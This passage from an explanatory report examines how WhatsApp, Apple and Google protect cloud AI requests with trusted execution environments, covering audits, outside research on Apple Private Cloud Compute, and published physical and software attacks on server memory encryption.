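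The auditors define "resolved" as meaning that an issue "has been sufficiently resolved". The label records their judgement that a change had dealt with the flaw by the time they checked. It doesn't guarantee that the change had no side effects or that Meta kept it in later versions. A flaw could also be marked resolved when Meta had followed only part of the recommendation, as with the missing revocation check for accelerators.

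Some fixes replaced much more than the faulty code. For example, Meta moved to vLLM to stop loading models from files that could contain executable code. This resolved the flaw, but vLLM is a large program that the February audit had not covered. The program that now starts the CVM was another major addition, although NCC Group's own review covered a version of it.

NCC Group also used the label "Fixed" where Meta had made a different change from the one recommended. Bakos Lang and colleagues had found that the main service ran with full administrator rights, and recommended restricting them. Meta instead put the service in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the operating system. NCC Group accepted this as a suitable alternative. Trail of Bits had reviewed a proposal for such containers and warned that they would not prevent every escape. A malicious program that escaped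 could also produce false attestation reports about the software in the containers.

Outsiders cannot easily trace the fixes. Hess and colleagues identify most of them by numbers from Meta's internal code system, which the public cannot look up. They also don't link the fixed software to a measurement in the transparency log, so researchers cannot use their account to confirm that a particular server includes the fixes.

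Even so, the two WhatsApp audits give readers much more information than NCC Group's public account of Google's system. They show what Meta changed, when the auditors checked the changes and why Meta left some problems unfixed. NCC Group's account includes no retest of the findings marked "Reported", so readers can't tell from it whether Google fixed them.

### Publication and later changes

The Trail of Bits and NCC Group reports probably became public on or soon after 26 August 2025. Trail of Bits gave Meta a draft on 4 March and the final report on 26 August, and NCC Group's report is also dated 26 August. Trail of Bits' online catalogue dates the review by Hess and colleagues to August 2025, and heise online described both audits as published when it covered the release of WhatsApp's writing assistance. The article of April 2026 drew lessons from an audit that was already public.

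In the introduction to that article, Trail of Bits says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This overstates the fixes, because the article later gives the same totals as the audit, including four partly resolved issues, two of them rated high severity.

Trail of Bits also argues that the flaws were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental problems with TEEs. This fairly describes the missing checks that Meta fixed in its own code, but it is less accurate for the two high-severity issues that remained. One is that outsiders cannot rebuild the software, partly because Meta has not published all the source code. The other is that attestation does not show who controls a genuine processor, which is a limit of attestation itself.

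Hess and colleagues advised Meta to commission narrower reviews as the system developed, especially of side channels, accelerator attestation and attacks from the host machine. The 2025 results cannot show whether the fixes survived Meta's later changes to the system.

By August 2025, Meta had published rules for paying outside researchers who report flaws in Private Processing. Hess and colleagues recommended giving these researchers open-source tools to run the CVM software on ordinary cloud services and compare its measurements with the public log.

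## Apple Private Cloud Compute: inspection by outside researchers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features of iPhones, iPads and Macs, when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple promises that nobody except the user can read the data in a request, not even staff with administrative access to the servers. In October 2024, ten months before the WhatsApp audits came out, Apple gave outside researchers the kind of tools that Trail of Bits later recommended to Meta. Anyone with a suitable Mac can download the service's server software, run it and look for flaws.

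An audit covers one version and lasts an agreed number of days, whereas researchers can examine every version that Apple publishes. But nobody has to examine any particular part of the system, and researchers who find no flaws seldom publish that result, so users can learn which flaws have been reported but not how thoroughly anyone has looked.

### Software that anyone can download

Apple described the arrangement in *Private Cloud Compute* in June 2024. It records the measurement of each version of the server software in a public transparency log, and a user's device encrypts requests only for servers whose measurement is in the log. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if related updates come out first. A device might therefore send requests to a new version for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. The log entry would remain as evidence,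 because Apple cannot remove one without detection. Google's 2025 log was useful only to people Google had given access to its internal systems.

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools for outside researchers. The main one is a virtual research environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can start a published version, send requests to demonstration models, alter the programs and watch what happens. Apple had to adapt the start-up process and the core of the operating system to make this possible, and the environment only simulates the Secure Enclave, the part of Apple's chips that protects encryption keys. Researchers can use it to study how the software behaves, but not how well the chips resist attack or how Apple has configured its live servers.

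Apple has published the source code of some security-critical parts, including the program that checks attestations and the filter on server logs. But Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that outsiders cannot compile this code into the deployed programs. Outside researchers have to work from the compiled programs, as those who study WhatsApp's images do, and Apple has removed the internal labels that would make these programs easier to follow.

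Apple also pays researchers who report flaws. In the 2024 price list, the top reward of $1 million is for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code on a server with any privileges they want. Remote access to users' requests earns up to $250,000. Reaching the same data from a privileged position on the network, which is closer to what an insider could do, earns up to $150,000. Running code that attestation doesn't cover earns up to $100,000.

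### Four of the five requirements

Apple built the service around five requirements. One, stateless computation, requires a server to use each request only to answer it and to keep nothing afterwards, not even in its logs. The server deletes the request after answering and regularly recycles the memory that handled it. The Secure Enclave also generates new random keys for the server's data storage at every restart and never saves them, so a restart makes any data left there unreadable.

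In 2024, Apple said that its servers kept data only until they had returned a response, but a newer feature apparently keeps some data longer than that. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an expanded version of Apple's security guide in July 2026. Its copy of the guide's contents list includes an agent for longer conversations "with bounded cross-request state".

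Enforceable guarantees are protections that hardware or software imposes, rather than rules that staff promise to follow. For example, the load balancers that distribute requests among servers don't have the keys to decrypt those requests, so an engineer who turns on extra logging on a load balancer during a fault cannot expose what users wrote.

Like Google and Meta, Apple relies on an outside relay and blinded tokens for non-targetability, but it also has each device encrypt a request for only some of the servers. A load balancer picks those servers without knowing who is asking. For example, if a device encrypted each request for 20 out of 10,000 servers, someone who controlled one server could decrypt about one request in 500 and could not choose whose. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access may already have broken some of a server's hardware protections, and it tries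 to make such an attack less useful.

Verifiable transparency means that researchers can check whether the published software works as Apple promises and whether the production servers run that software. Attestation and the transparency log let them identify the software the servers run, but someone has to read and test it to find out whether it works as promised.

### No privileged runtime access

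In an ordinary cloud service, administrators can open a command line on a live server to deal with an outage. Apple gives the example of an administrator who accidentally copies users' data while backing up a failing server. Criminals who steal an administrator's password get the same access. A company can write careful rules about who may use the command line, but it is hard to limit what they do with it.

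Apple requires that its Private Cloud Compute servers have no interface that lets staff get around the privacy protections, even in an emergency. Staff must also be unable to create one while a server is running, for instance by loading more software.

Apple left remote command lines and interactive debugging tools out of the server software, and nobody can turn on the developer mode that would allow debugging. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and the only log entries and metrics they can send out are those whose form Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand. A programmer who wants to record something new has to change the software, which produces a new measurement and a new entry in the public log.

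The hardware enforces the ban on extra software. A server can run only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list when the server starts, and nobody can change it afterwards. The operating system also prevents programs from bypassing the list by generating new code as they run.

Outside researchers can search the software Apple publishes for Private Cloud Compute to see whether it includes a command line. This is easier to check than whether Google's 2025 lists of permitted administrator commands were complete, which NCC Group could not confirm.

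The requirement addresses administrators of running servers but does much less about the people who write and approve the software. An engineer could add a log field that carries a few words of each request, or hide the copying in a long, tedious program. Apple says several independent layers of review help prevent leaks through logs, but Apple runs those reviews. If the reviewers missed the change, or if Apple's managers had ordered it, the altered version would receive a normal entry in the transparency log and users' devices would accept it, so any remaining protection would depend on an outsider finding the code.

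Outsiders have found at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how one of the security firm's researchers used the virtual research environment to study the program that prepares a server at startup. The program did not properly check the files it unpacked, so an attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and send operating data about users' requests to another machine. A function that should have checked part of the configuration was empty in the published source code.

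In the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, Apple describes the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position" who might leak sensitive information. An employee inside the data centre's network would be better placed to do this than an outsider, so the flaw is directly relevant to insider risk. Apple fixed the flaw in a later release and paid $150,000, the most that the 2024 price list offers for an attack from such a position. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* (Wondrasek, 2026) attributes the problem to configuration files that attestation did not measure. If so, it resembles the unmeasured settings file that Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp.

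The case is good evidence for Apple's approach, since an outsider found the flaw with public tools and Apple fixed it. It also shows that the approach depends heavily on outsiders being willing to examine the code closely. Anyone who downloaded the source code could see the empty function, but a researcher had to work out why it mattered.

### The audits that Apple commissioned

Apple has also published commissioned audits of a narrow part of the system. On a support page dated 20 July 2026, Apple lists four SOC 3 reports, which are public summaries of an accounting firm's examination of a company's controls. They cover the provisioning system, through which Apple checks new servers and issues their certificates. Apple plans a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The most recent report listed covers the period up to 30 April 2026, before the service moved to Google's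 data centres.

Provisioning matters because a device will not send data to a server that lacks one of these certificates. WhatsApp's app had no comparable check during the 2025 audits. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components at the factory, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the machine again when it arrives at the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. In *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), Apple adds that people from three separate teams must take part before it issues any certificates. This protects against collusion better than a second signature from someone on the same team.

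The accountants found the provisioning controls effective but did not examine physical security at three outside firms that house some of the servers. Apple states on its support page that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services. The reports are free to download, but their terms allow only Apple, certain security researchers and business customers to rely on them, which excludes ordinary iPhone owners.

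Apple said in October 2024 that it had given "third-party auditors" early access to its research tools. It did not name them or describe what they found. Its certification pages list no commissioned review of the server software comparable to NCC Group's work for Google and Meta.

### Testing the tokens from outside

Dittmar and colleagues, at two German universities, examined the part of the system that runs on users' devices. Apple had published much of the protocol, and the researchers wanted to know whether its devices and servers followed it. They first switched off one of macOS's main protections on a Mac mini so that they could watch the messages between its background programs. They then used a security-research model of the iPhone 16 to confirm that iPhones use the same implementation.

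The devices used Apple's published protocol, but users had little control over when they did so. On the Mac, rewriting or proofreading a text stayed on the device, whereas summarising it sent the text to Apple's servers. The device did not tell users where their text was processed, and no setting kept all the work local. Dittmar and colleagues' list of features shows the Mac producing automatic email previews by itself, so their claim that switching on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to the servers seems too strong.

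Most of their findings concern tokens. Apple first checks that a user is entitled to the service and gives the device a long-lived blinded token. The device presents this token through the relay and receives a batch of one-time tokens. For each request, it shows a one-time token to the gateway and encrypts the long-lived token together with the request so that only the chosen servers can read them.

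The researchers extracted the tokens from a device's password store, changed them and made ordinary requests to see what Apple's servers would accept.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaced one or both kinds of token with those of another Mac | The service worked in every combination |
| Used expired one-time tokens | The request failed |
| Used a one-time token again | It worked between two and five times, then stopped |
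| Replaced the whole long-lived token with zeros | The request failed |
| Replaced only the long-lived token's signature, random number or type with zeros | The service worked, even with all three replaced |

According to Apple's documentation, a server checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived token that accompanies it. Using another Mac's tokens worked, which shows that the servers did not do this. They also did not check the long-lived token's signature, although the published source code contains that check. The researchers concluded that Apple had not activated it.

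These errors mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. They did not let anyone into the service without a valid one-time token, and none of the tests exposed another user's request. Token reuse contradicts Apple's description of the tokens as single-use, and two requests with the same token would be easy to connect. But the researchers had to restore a used token from a backup to reuse it, so this should be rare in normal use.

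A less conspicuous detail affects privacy more directly. Each one-time token should contain a random number, but Apple's devices calculate it from the long-lived token and a second value called a salt:

number = SHA-256(long-lived token joined to salt)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, so anyone with both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation, confirm that the tokens belong together and work out which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request should receive all three. An attacker who controlled a server could link repeated requests from one device, but only those that reached that server, and would not learn the owner's name unless the text revealed it. The salt is meant to let servers check that the tokens match. The servers accepted tokens that did not match, so users apparently bore this small risk without the benefit of the check.

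The skipped signature check is also relevant to verifiable transparency. A researcher who had read only the source code would have concluded that Apple's servers verify the signature, and only a test of the working service showed that they don't. The study did not break Apple's encryption, its relay or the blinded signatures. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

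Dittmar and colleagues also built a chat program that sent thousands of test questions to Apple's model between December 2025 and early March 2026. They found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests, and treat this as support for Apple's promise not to store requests. The test could detect a model that draws on earlier conversations, but it is weak support for the promise because a server can store every request without changing its answers.

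### Knowing which program runs and what it does

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small system that does this with photographs. They studied Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode that Apple introduced in September 2026 to prove that a picture came from a real iPhone sensor. The sensor signs the raw image, and the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, where a server checks the signatures, turns the raw data into an ordinary JPEG and has the result signed. The server has to decrypt the photograph to do this, and Husain and Nguyen asked what stops an approved program from learning from the pictures it processes.

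They write the condition for accepting a server as a formula. Let B be the server's program, m(B) its measurement and L the set of measurements in the transparency log. The device accepts the program, written A(B) = 1, under this condition:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is in". The hardware must attest to the measurement, and the measurement must be in the log. The formula doesn't cover what B does with a photograph. Suppose that program B₀ develops the photograph R and keeps nothing, while B₁ develops it in the same way but secretly keeps some information about it. If Apple has logged both, then A(B₀) = A(B₁) = 1. If both also return the same picture in about the same time, the user can't tell from the results which program ran. The device can detect that the two measurements differ, but a measurement doesn't show whether a program keeps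 data.

The idea long predates cloud AI. Husain and Nguyen quote a 2004 paper in which Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued that attestation certifies exactly which program is on a remote machine, and that people then simply trust the program's maker about how it behaves.

To demonstrate the problem, Husain and Nguyen ran two servers and a client on one computer, with a software key in place of the security hardware and a small signed log. They sent 27 public-domain photographs to each server. Both servers passed the client's checks every time and returned byte-identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed B₁'s measurement from the log, the client rejected B₁, which confirmed that the checks were working.

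B₁ had meanwhile used a reduced copy of each photograph, 64 by 64 pixels, for one step of training a tiny neural network. Such a step produces a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the network. B₁ saved the part of the gradient that belonged to one artificial neuron. That neuron multiplies each pixel value x by a weight and then adds a constant called the bias. For a single picture, the gradients obey a simple rule:

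gradient for the weight = gradient for the bias × x

Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient therefore gives the pixel's value. For example, if the gradients are 0.12 and 0.2, the value is 0.6. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, which take up 48 KB at four bytes each. This matches the roughly 48 KB that B₁ kept for each photograph. The reconstructions differed from the reduced pictures by at most 0.00000006 per pixel because of rounding.

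B₁ was at most about two milliseconds slower than B₀ in the tests with the 27 photographs. Husain and Nguyen say a client that measured very precisely might notice the delay, but their model of Apple's acceptance rule does not include timing.

The number of photographs adds little to the argument, because the researchers put both programs in the log themselves and the formula alone shows that the client had to accept them. B₁ could also have saved the reduced picture directly, with the same result. The gradient is still instructive because it looks like ordinary training data, so someone searching a server for stored photographs might overlook it.

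This was a test model, not Apple's system, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. Their model also left out some of Apple's defences. B₁ wrote its data to a disk and could have kept it there indefinitely. On an Apple server, the data would become unreadable at the next restart, so a dishonest program would also need a way to send it out. Apple could approve software that allowed this, but it would have to put that software in the log too.

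Inspection is the best reply to Husain and Nguyen, whose experiment doesn't include it. Apple publishes the programs that correspond to the log entries, so researchers could examine B₁ and find the code that saves the gradient. Apple would also have left permanent evidence against itself, which should discourage any company that expects competent people to look.

Husain and Nguyen accept that the published programs help, but they list several obstacles. Compiled programs are hard to read, and the 90-day rule can delay their release. Researchers would have to examine settings and model weights as well as ordinary code, because a neural network can react to particular inputs in ways that the code does not reveal. Even a reproducible build would establish only that the program matches its source code, which someone would still have to understand.

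The reply therefore rebuts the claim that nobody could detect B₁, but it doesn't justify the stronger promise that Apple cannot obtain the data, because inspection might reveal the program only after it had processed many photographs. Husain and Nguyen recommend denying the photo program permanent storage and outside connections unless it needs them and an independent reviewer has checked them. Researchers could verify this restriction more easily than the absence of hidden learning, because they could look for ways data might leave the program without having to understand every calculation.

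### On Google's machines

Apple extended the service to Google Cloud in June 2026 because its new models needed more powerful accelerators. These models, which Apple built with the technology behind Google's Gemini, handle complex reasoning and tasks that use other software. They run on NVIDIA accelerators in confidential mode and on Intel processors with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Google's Titan security chip provides further evidence about the machine.

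Apple has kept its five requirements and does not rely only on the confidential virtual machines. It includes everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application in the trusted computing base, and says the ban on privileged access applies to all of it. Apple therefore wants to deny the host's administrators a command line, which would also make it harder for them to observe the protected software through side channels.

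For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. A root of trust is the hardware and key from which a chain of signatures starts. Someone who stole a signing key for Intel processors could forge a report from Intel's chain, but would still have to defeat the other company's chain.

The second root doesn't protect against a genuine component that leaks data. The accelerator and the processor both handle readable data, so a hidden flaw in either could expose it while every signature remained valid. The two companies have to be independent of each other, but not necessarily of the company that owns the data centre. If Titan supplies one of the roots, Google both makes that chip and runs the data centre, so an attacker inside Google would have one independent root left to defeat.

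Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. The ledger should make it difficult to add an outside machine unnoticed, as an attacker could have done at WhatsApp in early 2025, but it cannot rule out tampering after a machine is registered. Apple's announcement doesn't explain whether users' devices check the ledger before they send a request.

### Whose insiders matter now

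Apple designs the chips in its own servers, writes their software and approves each machine. When Private Cloud Compute runs on Google Cloud, employees of more companies could damage its protections.

| Company | What its insiders may control | Main limit on them |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Server software, the log, the hardware ledger and the software on users' devices | Outsiders can inspect the published software |
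| Google | The machines, the buildings and Titan | Devices accept only software that Apple has approved |
| Intel and NVIDIA | Chips, firmware and the keys behind their attestations | A second company's root of trust |
| Relay operator | Users' network addresses | It cannot decrypt the requests |

Google's staff gain physical access to machines that process Apple users' data, but not control of the software. Apple's staff no longer control the buildings, but this hardly limits them. Someone who could get a malicious program approved at Apple would not need to touch a server, because Google's machines would run it like any other approved version.

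The extension adds insiders at Google, Intel and NVIDIA, while the most powerful insiders remain at Apple. But it makes some attacks harder to carry out alone, because an Apple engineer who wanted to tamper with a machine would need Google's help, and a Google technician who wanted to change the approved software would need Apple's. A court could order both companies to help, as it could order Google and its relay operator.

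### The promised guide and research access

In June 2026, Apple promised to publish all the programs for the Google Cloud version, update its security guide and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bounty programme. Access to live servers would improve on the virtual research environment, because researchers could test the actual chips and settings. Apple said the guide and the details of the research programme would follow "later this year".

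There was no sign of either by late summer. The expanded contents list that ConductAtlas copied in July 2026 has new chapters on agents, image generation and video analysis, but none on Google Cloud. Apple published nothing on its security research blog about access to the Google servers between the June announcement and its next post, on 15 September, which introduced the camera mode. Wondrasek wrote in August that the bounty programme already covered the Google Cloud version, but may only have been repeating Apple's promise.

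Until research access opens, outsiders know much less about the Google Cloud version than about the one on Apple's chips. Requests were already going to Google's machines before Apple had put all its protections in place.

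## Physical attacks on the security hardware that audits leave out

None of the audits of Google's and WhatsApp's services tested whether AMD's processors protect data from someone with physical access to the server. The auditors either assumed that they do or relied on physical security to prevent such access. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment to get past the memory encryption in server processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks.

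### Why encrypted memory leaked

The memory modules that hold a TEE's encrypted data plug into slots on the motherboard. In all three attacks, the researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot. The interposer handles only ciphertext, but this can reveal more than it should. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current TEEs use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

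Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address. Someone who sees one ciphertext there on Monday, a different one on Tuesday and Monday's again on Wednesday knows that the answer changed and then changed back. If they learn the answer for any one of those days, they can work out the other two. An attacker can use the same reasoning to work out a secret key from a calculation that uses it.

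Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), began on PCs, where it protected a few hundred megabytes of memory and varied the encryption each time the processor wrote data. The server version has to protect up to a terabyte, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the stronger encryption would considerably slow a server with that much memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in its current processors. The weakness will therefore last as long as those processors stay in service.

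### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM interposer for less than 50 euros. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. Battering RAM worked despite the fixes Intel and AMD had issued for a similar attack that the team published in 2024. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and requires only limited access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff could provide.

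A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which only observes memory traffic. Intel (2025) accepts that both WireTap and Battering RAM can expose the keys that SGX uses for attestation. Secret Network, a blockchain service, relies on TEEs in computers run by its participants. According to Goodin, the attacks could let a participant process other people's private data outside the TEE and still send valid attestations.

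With TEE.fail, the team extended its work to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. Chuang and colleagues attacked an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies its attestations. They could then sign false reports for SGX and for TDX, Intel's CVM technology. They also extracted signing keys from software inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this kind. They do not report obtaining AMD's own attestation keys.

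| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access | The motherboard | The memory modules | The memory modules and control of the operating system |
| Approximate cost | Under €50 | Low | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Reading and changing protected memory | SGX attestation keys | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD CVM |
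| NVIDIA's confidential accelerators | Not attacked | Not attacked | Attestation defeated, memory not read |

Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues say their own device could be built by hobbyists from second-hand parts. Goodin adds that the attack takes about three minutes and that one version of the device fits in a briefcase. The attacker doesn't have to reconnect the device afterwards.

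The researchers bypassed NVIDIA's protection without breaking into an accelerator. NVIDIA's attestation report did not identify the CVM that the accelerator was serving, so they could present a genuine report from an accelerator in another computer as their own. With that report and a forged Intel report, they ran a chat program for a language model that passed both checks even though the program had no TEE protection. An accelerator's attestation is therefore useful only if the processor beside it is trustworthy.

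### What the chipmakers exclude

Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against people with physical access and does not stop them from altering or replaying data. It therefore decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It does recommend an integrity mode, available on its newer processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that this later attack does not change its position.

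AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

NVIDIA excludes only some physical attacks, although Goodin reports that all three chipmakers exclude them. In August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, giving the example that interposers on memory and on the connection to the accelerator should not be able to leak data. The paper excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks", without saying how these differ from basic ones.

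NVIDIA's accelerators vary the encryption of every message they exchange with the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it would be "unacceptable" for repeated messages to produce the same ciphertext, because an attacker could learn from the repetition. But they leave data in the computer's main memory to Intel's and AMD's protections, which do produce the same ciphertext for repeated data. NVIDIA therefore relies on Intel and AMD to meet a goal for main memory that both companies disclaim. After the TEE.fail researchers defeated Intel's TDX, NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk when combined with protections such as TDX.

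When eight NVIDIA Hopper accelerators in one machine work together for a single CVM, the traffic on the wiring between them is unencrypted. The later Blackwell generation encrypts it. WhatsApp's H100 accelerators are Hopper chips, so if Meta uses them in this mode, readable data may pass over that wiring.

### How an exclusion disappears from the public claim

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the person whose data it processes. AMD provides this separation against software attacks, but its technical paper states that physical attacks are out of scope.

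Hess and colleagues applied the same exclusion in their WhatsApp audit, although they record that Meta wanted its guarantees to hold against insiders with physical access. NCC Group did much the same in its Google audit by leaving out AMD's platform. Neither Meta's nor Google's promise to users has an exception for physical attacks.

NCC Group judged hardware attacks on WhatsApp's servers infeasible, in part because they need special equipment. Two months later, Chuang and colleagues showed that one such attack costs little.

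Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations whose statements about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. He noted that the chipmakers recommend TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a top threat. HD Moore, a security researcher, was surprised that Intel and AMD declare physical access "out of scope when it's the entire point".

Moore's criticism goes slightly too far, because a TEE is still useful against a hacker who breaks in over the network. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company may also reasonably rely on that company's guards. That reasoning doesn't extend to Meta and Google's promises of protection from the companies themselves, because they employ the guards.

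### Why one chip can matter to a whole service

All the TEEs in Secret Network shared one master key. By extracting a secret from one machine's TEE, Chuang and colleagues could obtain that key and, with it, the whole network's private data. They did this on a copy of the system, not the live one.

AI services can avoid sharing such a key, but they have a similar problem if users' devices accept any genuine processor, as WhatsApp's app did when the auditors examined it. If a service runs on 10,000 processors and the manufacturer has sold five million of the same type, an attacker can buy any of the five million second-hand and try to extract its attestation key at home. The key is a number, so once extracted it can be copied to many fake servers, but the attacker still has to divert users' requests to them.

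A register of approved machines limits an attacker to the 10,000 processors that the company guards. Intel says owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control, which would let a user's device check that a machine is on the register. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to verify that a CVM is running in a data centre. After the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to adopt location checks or lists of trusted processors. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in its service is also a register of this kind.

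A register shows that the company approved a processor, but it doesn't rule out an earlier attack. Someone could extract a key from the processor in a warehouse and then send the processor on to the data centre. Because such an attack may leave no trace on the machine, the company needs records of who held the processor at each stage from the factory to the server hall. After that, seals on the enclosure can show whether anyone has opened it.

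### Two scenarios and the controls for them

The appendix on physical threats in Hess and colleagues' WhatsApp audit describes two scenarios.

An attacker can take over the security coprocessor, a small processor inside AMD's chip that produces attestation reports, or extract its signing key. The attacker can then make a report that names approved software while the machine runs something else. How long the attacker can keep forging reports depends on what was compromised. Breaking the coprocessor's ordinary firmware may reveal only the key for one security update, but breaking the program that starts that firmware may also reveal the keys for all later updates, so installing an update would not restore security.

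In the second scenario, the coprocessor works correctly and the machine runs approved software. The attacker steals the private key that the CVM uses for its encrypted connections, perhaps by disturbing the main processor's power supply at the right moment. This exposes users' data until the attestation expires, or for as long as the attacker keeps control of the CVM.

TEE.fail's results on AMD processors resemble the second scenario, but they cast doubt on the appendix's premise that AMD's design protects against someone who passively reads the memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys with an interposer that only reads, although they also controlled the machine's operating system. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's extra protections would stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD TEE.

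The appendix recommends controls for both scenarios.

| Control | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only AMD's Genoa generation or later | Cheap published attacks on the power supply of older chips | New kinds of attack |
| Lock servers in enclosures, inspect them on arrival and apply numbered seals | Tampering during delivery or in the server hall | Collusion by the people who apply and check the seals |
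| Issue certificates to Meta's own machines and log them publicly | Use of a processor from elsewhere | An attack on a registered processor |
| Keep certificate keys only in working memory and cut the power if someone opens the enclosure | Putting a server back into service after tampering | Staff who can issue a new certificate |
| Limit connection certificates to about an hour and machine certificates to about a day | Long use of a stolen connection key | Data that passes through in that time |
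| Use AMD's separate key for each chip, not the alternative that several chips can share | An attack on a hidden machine that exposes a key for other machines | Theft of one chip's key |

The last control concerns an alternative key that AMD offers. AMD keeps this key itself and sends it in encrypted form to a customer's processors. Hess and colleagues warn that an insider could extract the key from a single processor that never appears in the transparency log, so no outside auditor could detect the attack.

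These measures would work against a lone technician. Numbered seals protect much less against Meta as a whole if Meta's own security staff keep the list of numbers, which is why Hess and colleagues also want outside inspectors to take part. Even outside inspectors would not fully solve the problem if a court ordered the company to attack its own servers. Goodin raises this possibility for cloud companies and says it isn't clear whether governments could compel them to do so.

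### Attacks in 2026 that need only software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the generation before Genoa. Anyone with that secret can also produce the attestation key for an updated processor. Researchers previously needed physical access to extract Milan's keys, but guards cannstop an attack that runs as a program. The new attack makes the advice to refuse older processors considerably more urgent.

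Memory aliasing, the technique behind Battering RAM, no longer always requires physical access. In Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*, Tom Chothia of the University of Birmingham explains that earlier attacks of this type required it, whereas his team's attack on Windows PCs "just needs a script". That attack relies on consumer memory modules that let software rewrite information about their size. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used aliasing on ARM processors to defeat TrustZone, ARM's TEE technology, starting from an ordinary program without control of the operating system.

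Auditors who exclude aliasing because it is "physical" may also be excluding a version that an administrator could run without physical access to the server. The Windows and ARM results don't show that a script can break into a cloud AI server, but it would be safer to define exclusions by the access an attacker needs than by the name of a technique.

### Chips that only their maker can test

Google runs the models in Private AI Compute on its own TPUs, which are not among the products that TEE.fail defeated. Moore told Goodin that companies with large budgets can rely on custom hardware from the big cloud providers, such as Amazon's Nitro and Google's Titanium. He suggested that ordinary TEEs are the best option for companies that cannot afford it.

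If a company uses custom chips that it never sells, an attacker cannot buy one to practise on, and the company can track each chip from the factory to the data centre. Many accelerators also have their memory in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. This makes the 2025 attacks harder to repeat, but it is little evidence of protection against attacks on the power supply or the chip's debugging features.

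The same restrictions keep outside researchers from testing the hardware. Chuang and colleagues say that their results affect nearly all server TEEs "with commercially-available hardware", because that was the hardware they could obtain. Outsiders can't buy a TPU server, and NCC Group reported no tests of TPUs or of Amazon's Nitro boards. If a custom chip had a similar weakness, its maker's engineers might be the only people able to find it, and they would include the insiders the protection is meant to stop.

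The lack of published attacks on a chip is stronger evidence that it is secure when researchers can easily get hold of one. Suppose a chip has a 50% chance of a serious physical flaw. If researchers can buy the chip and would find and publish such a flaw nine times out of ten, the lack of a published attack lowers that chance to about 9%. If they can hardly ever get one, and would find and publish the flaw only one time in twenty, the chance falls only to about 49%.

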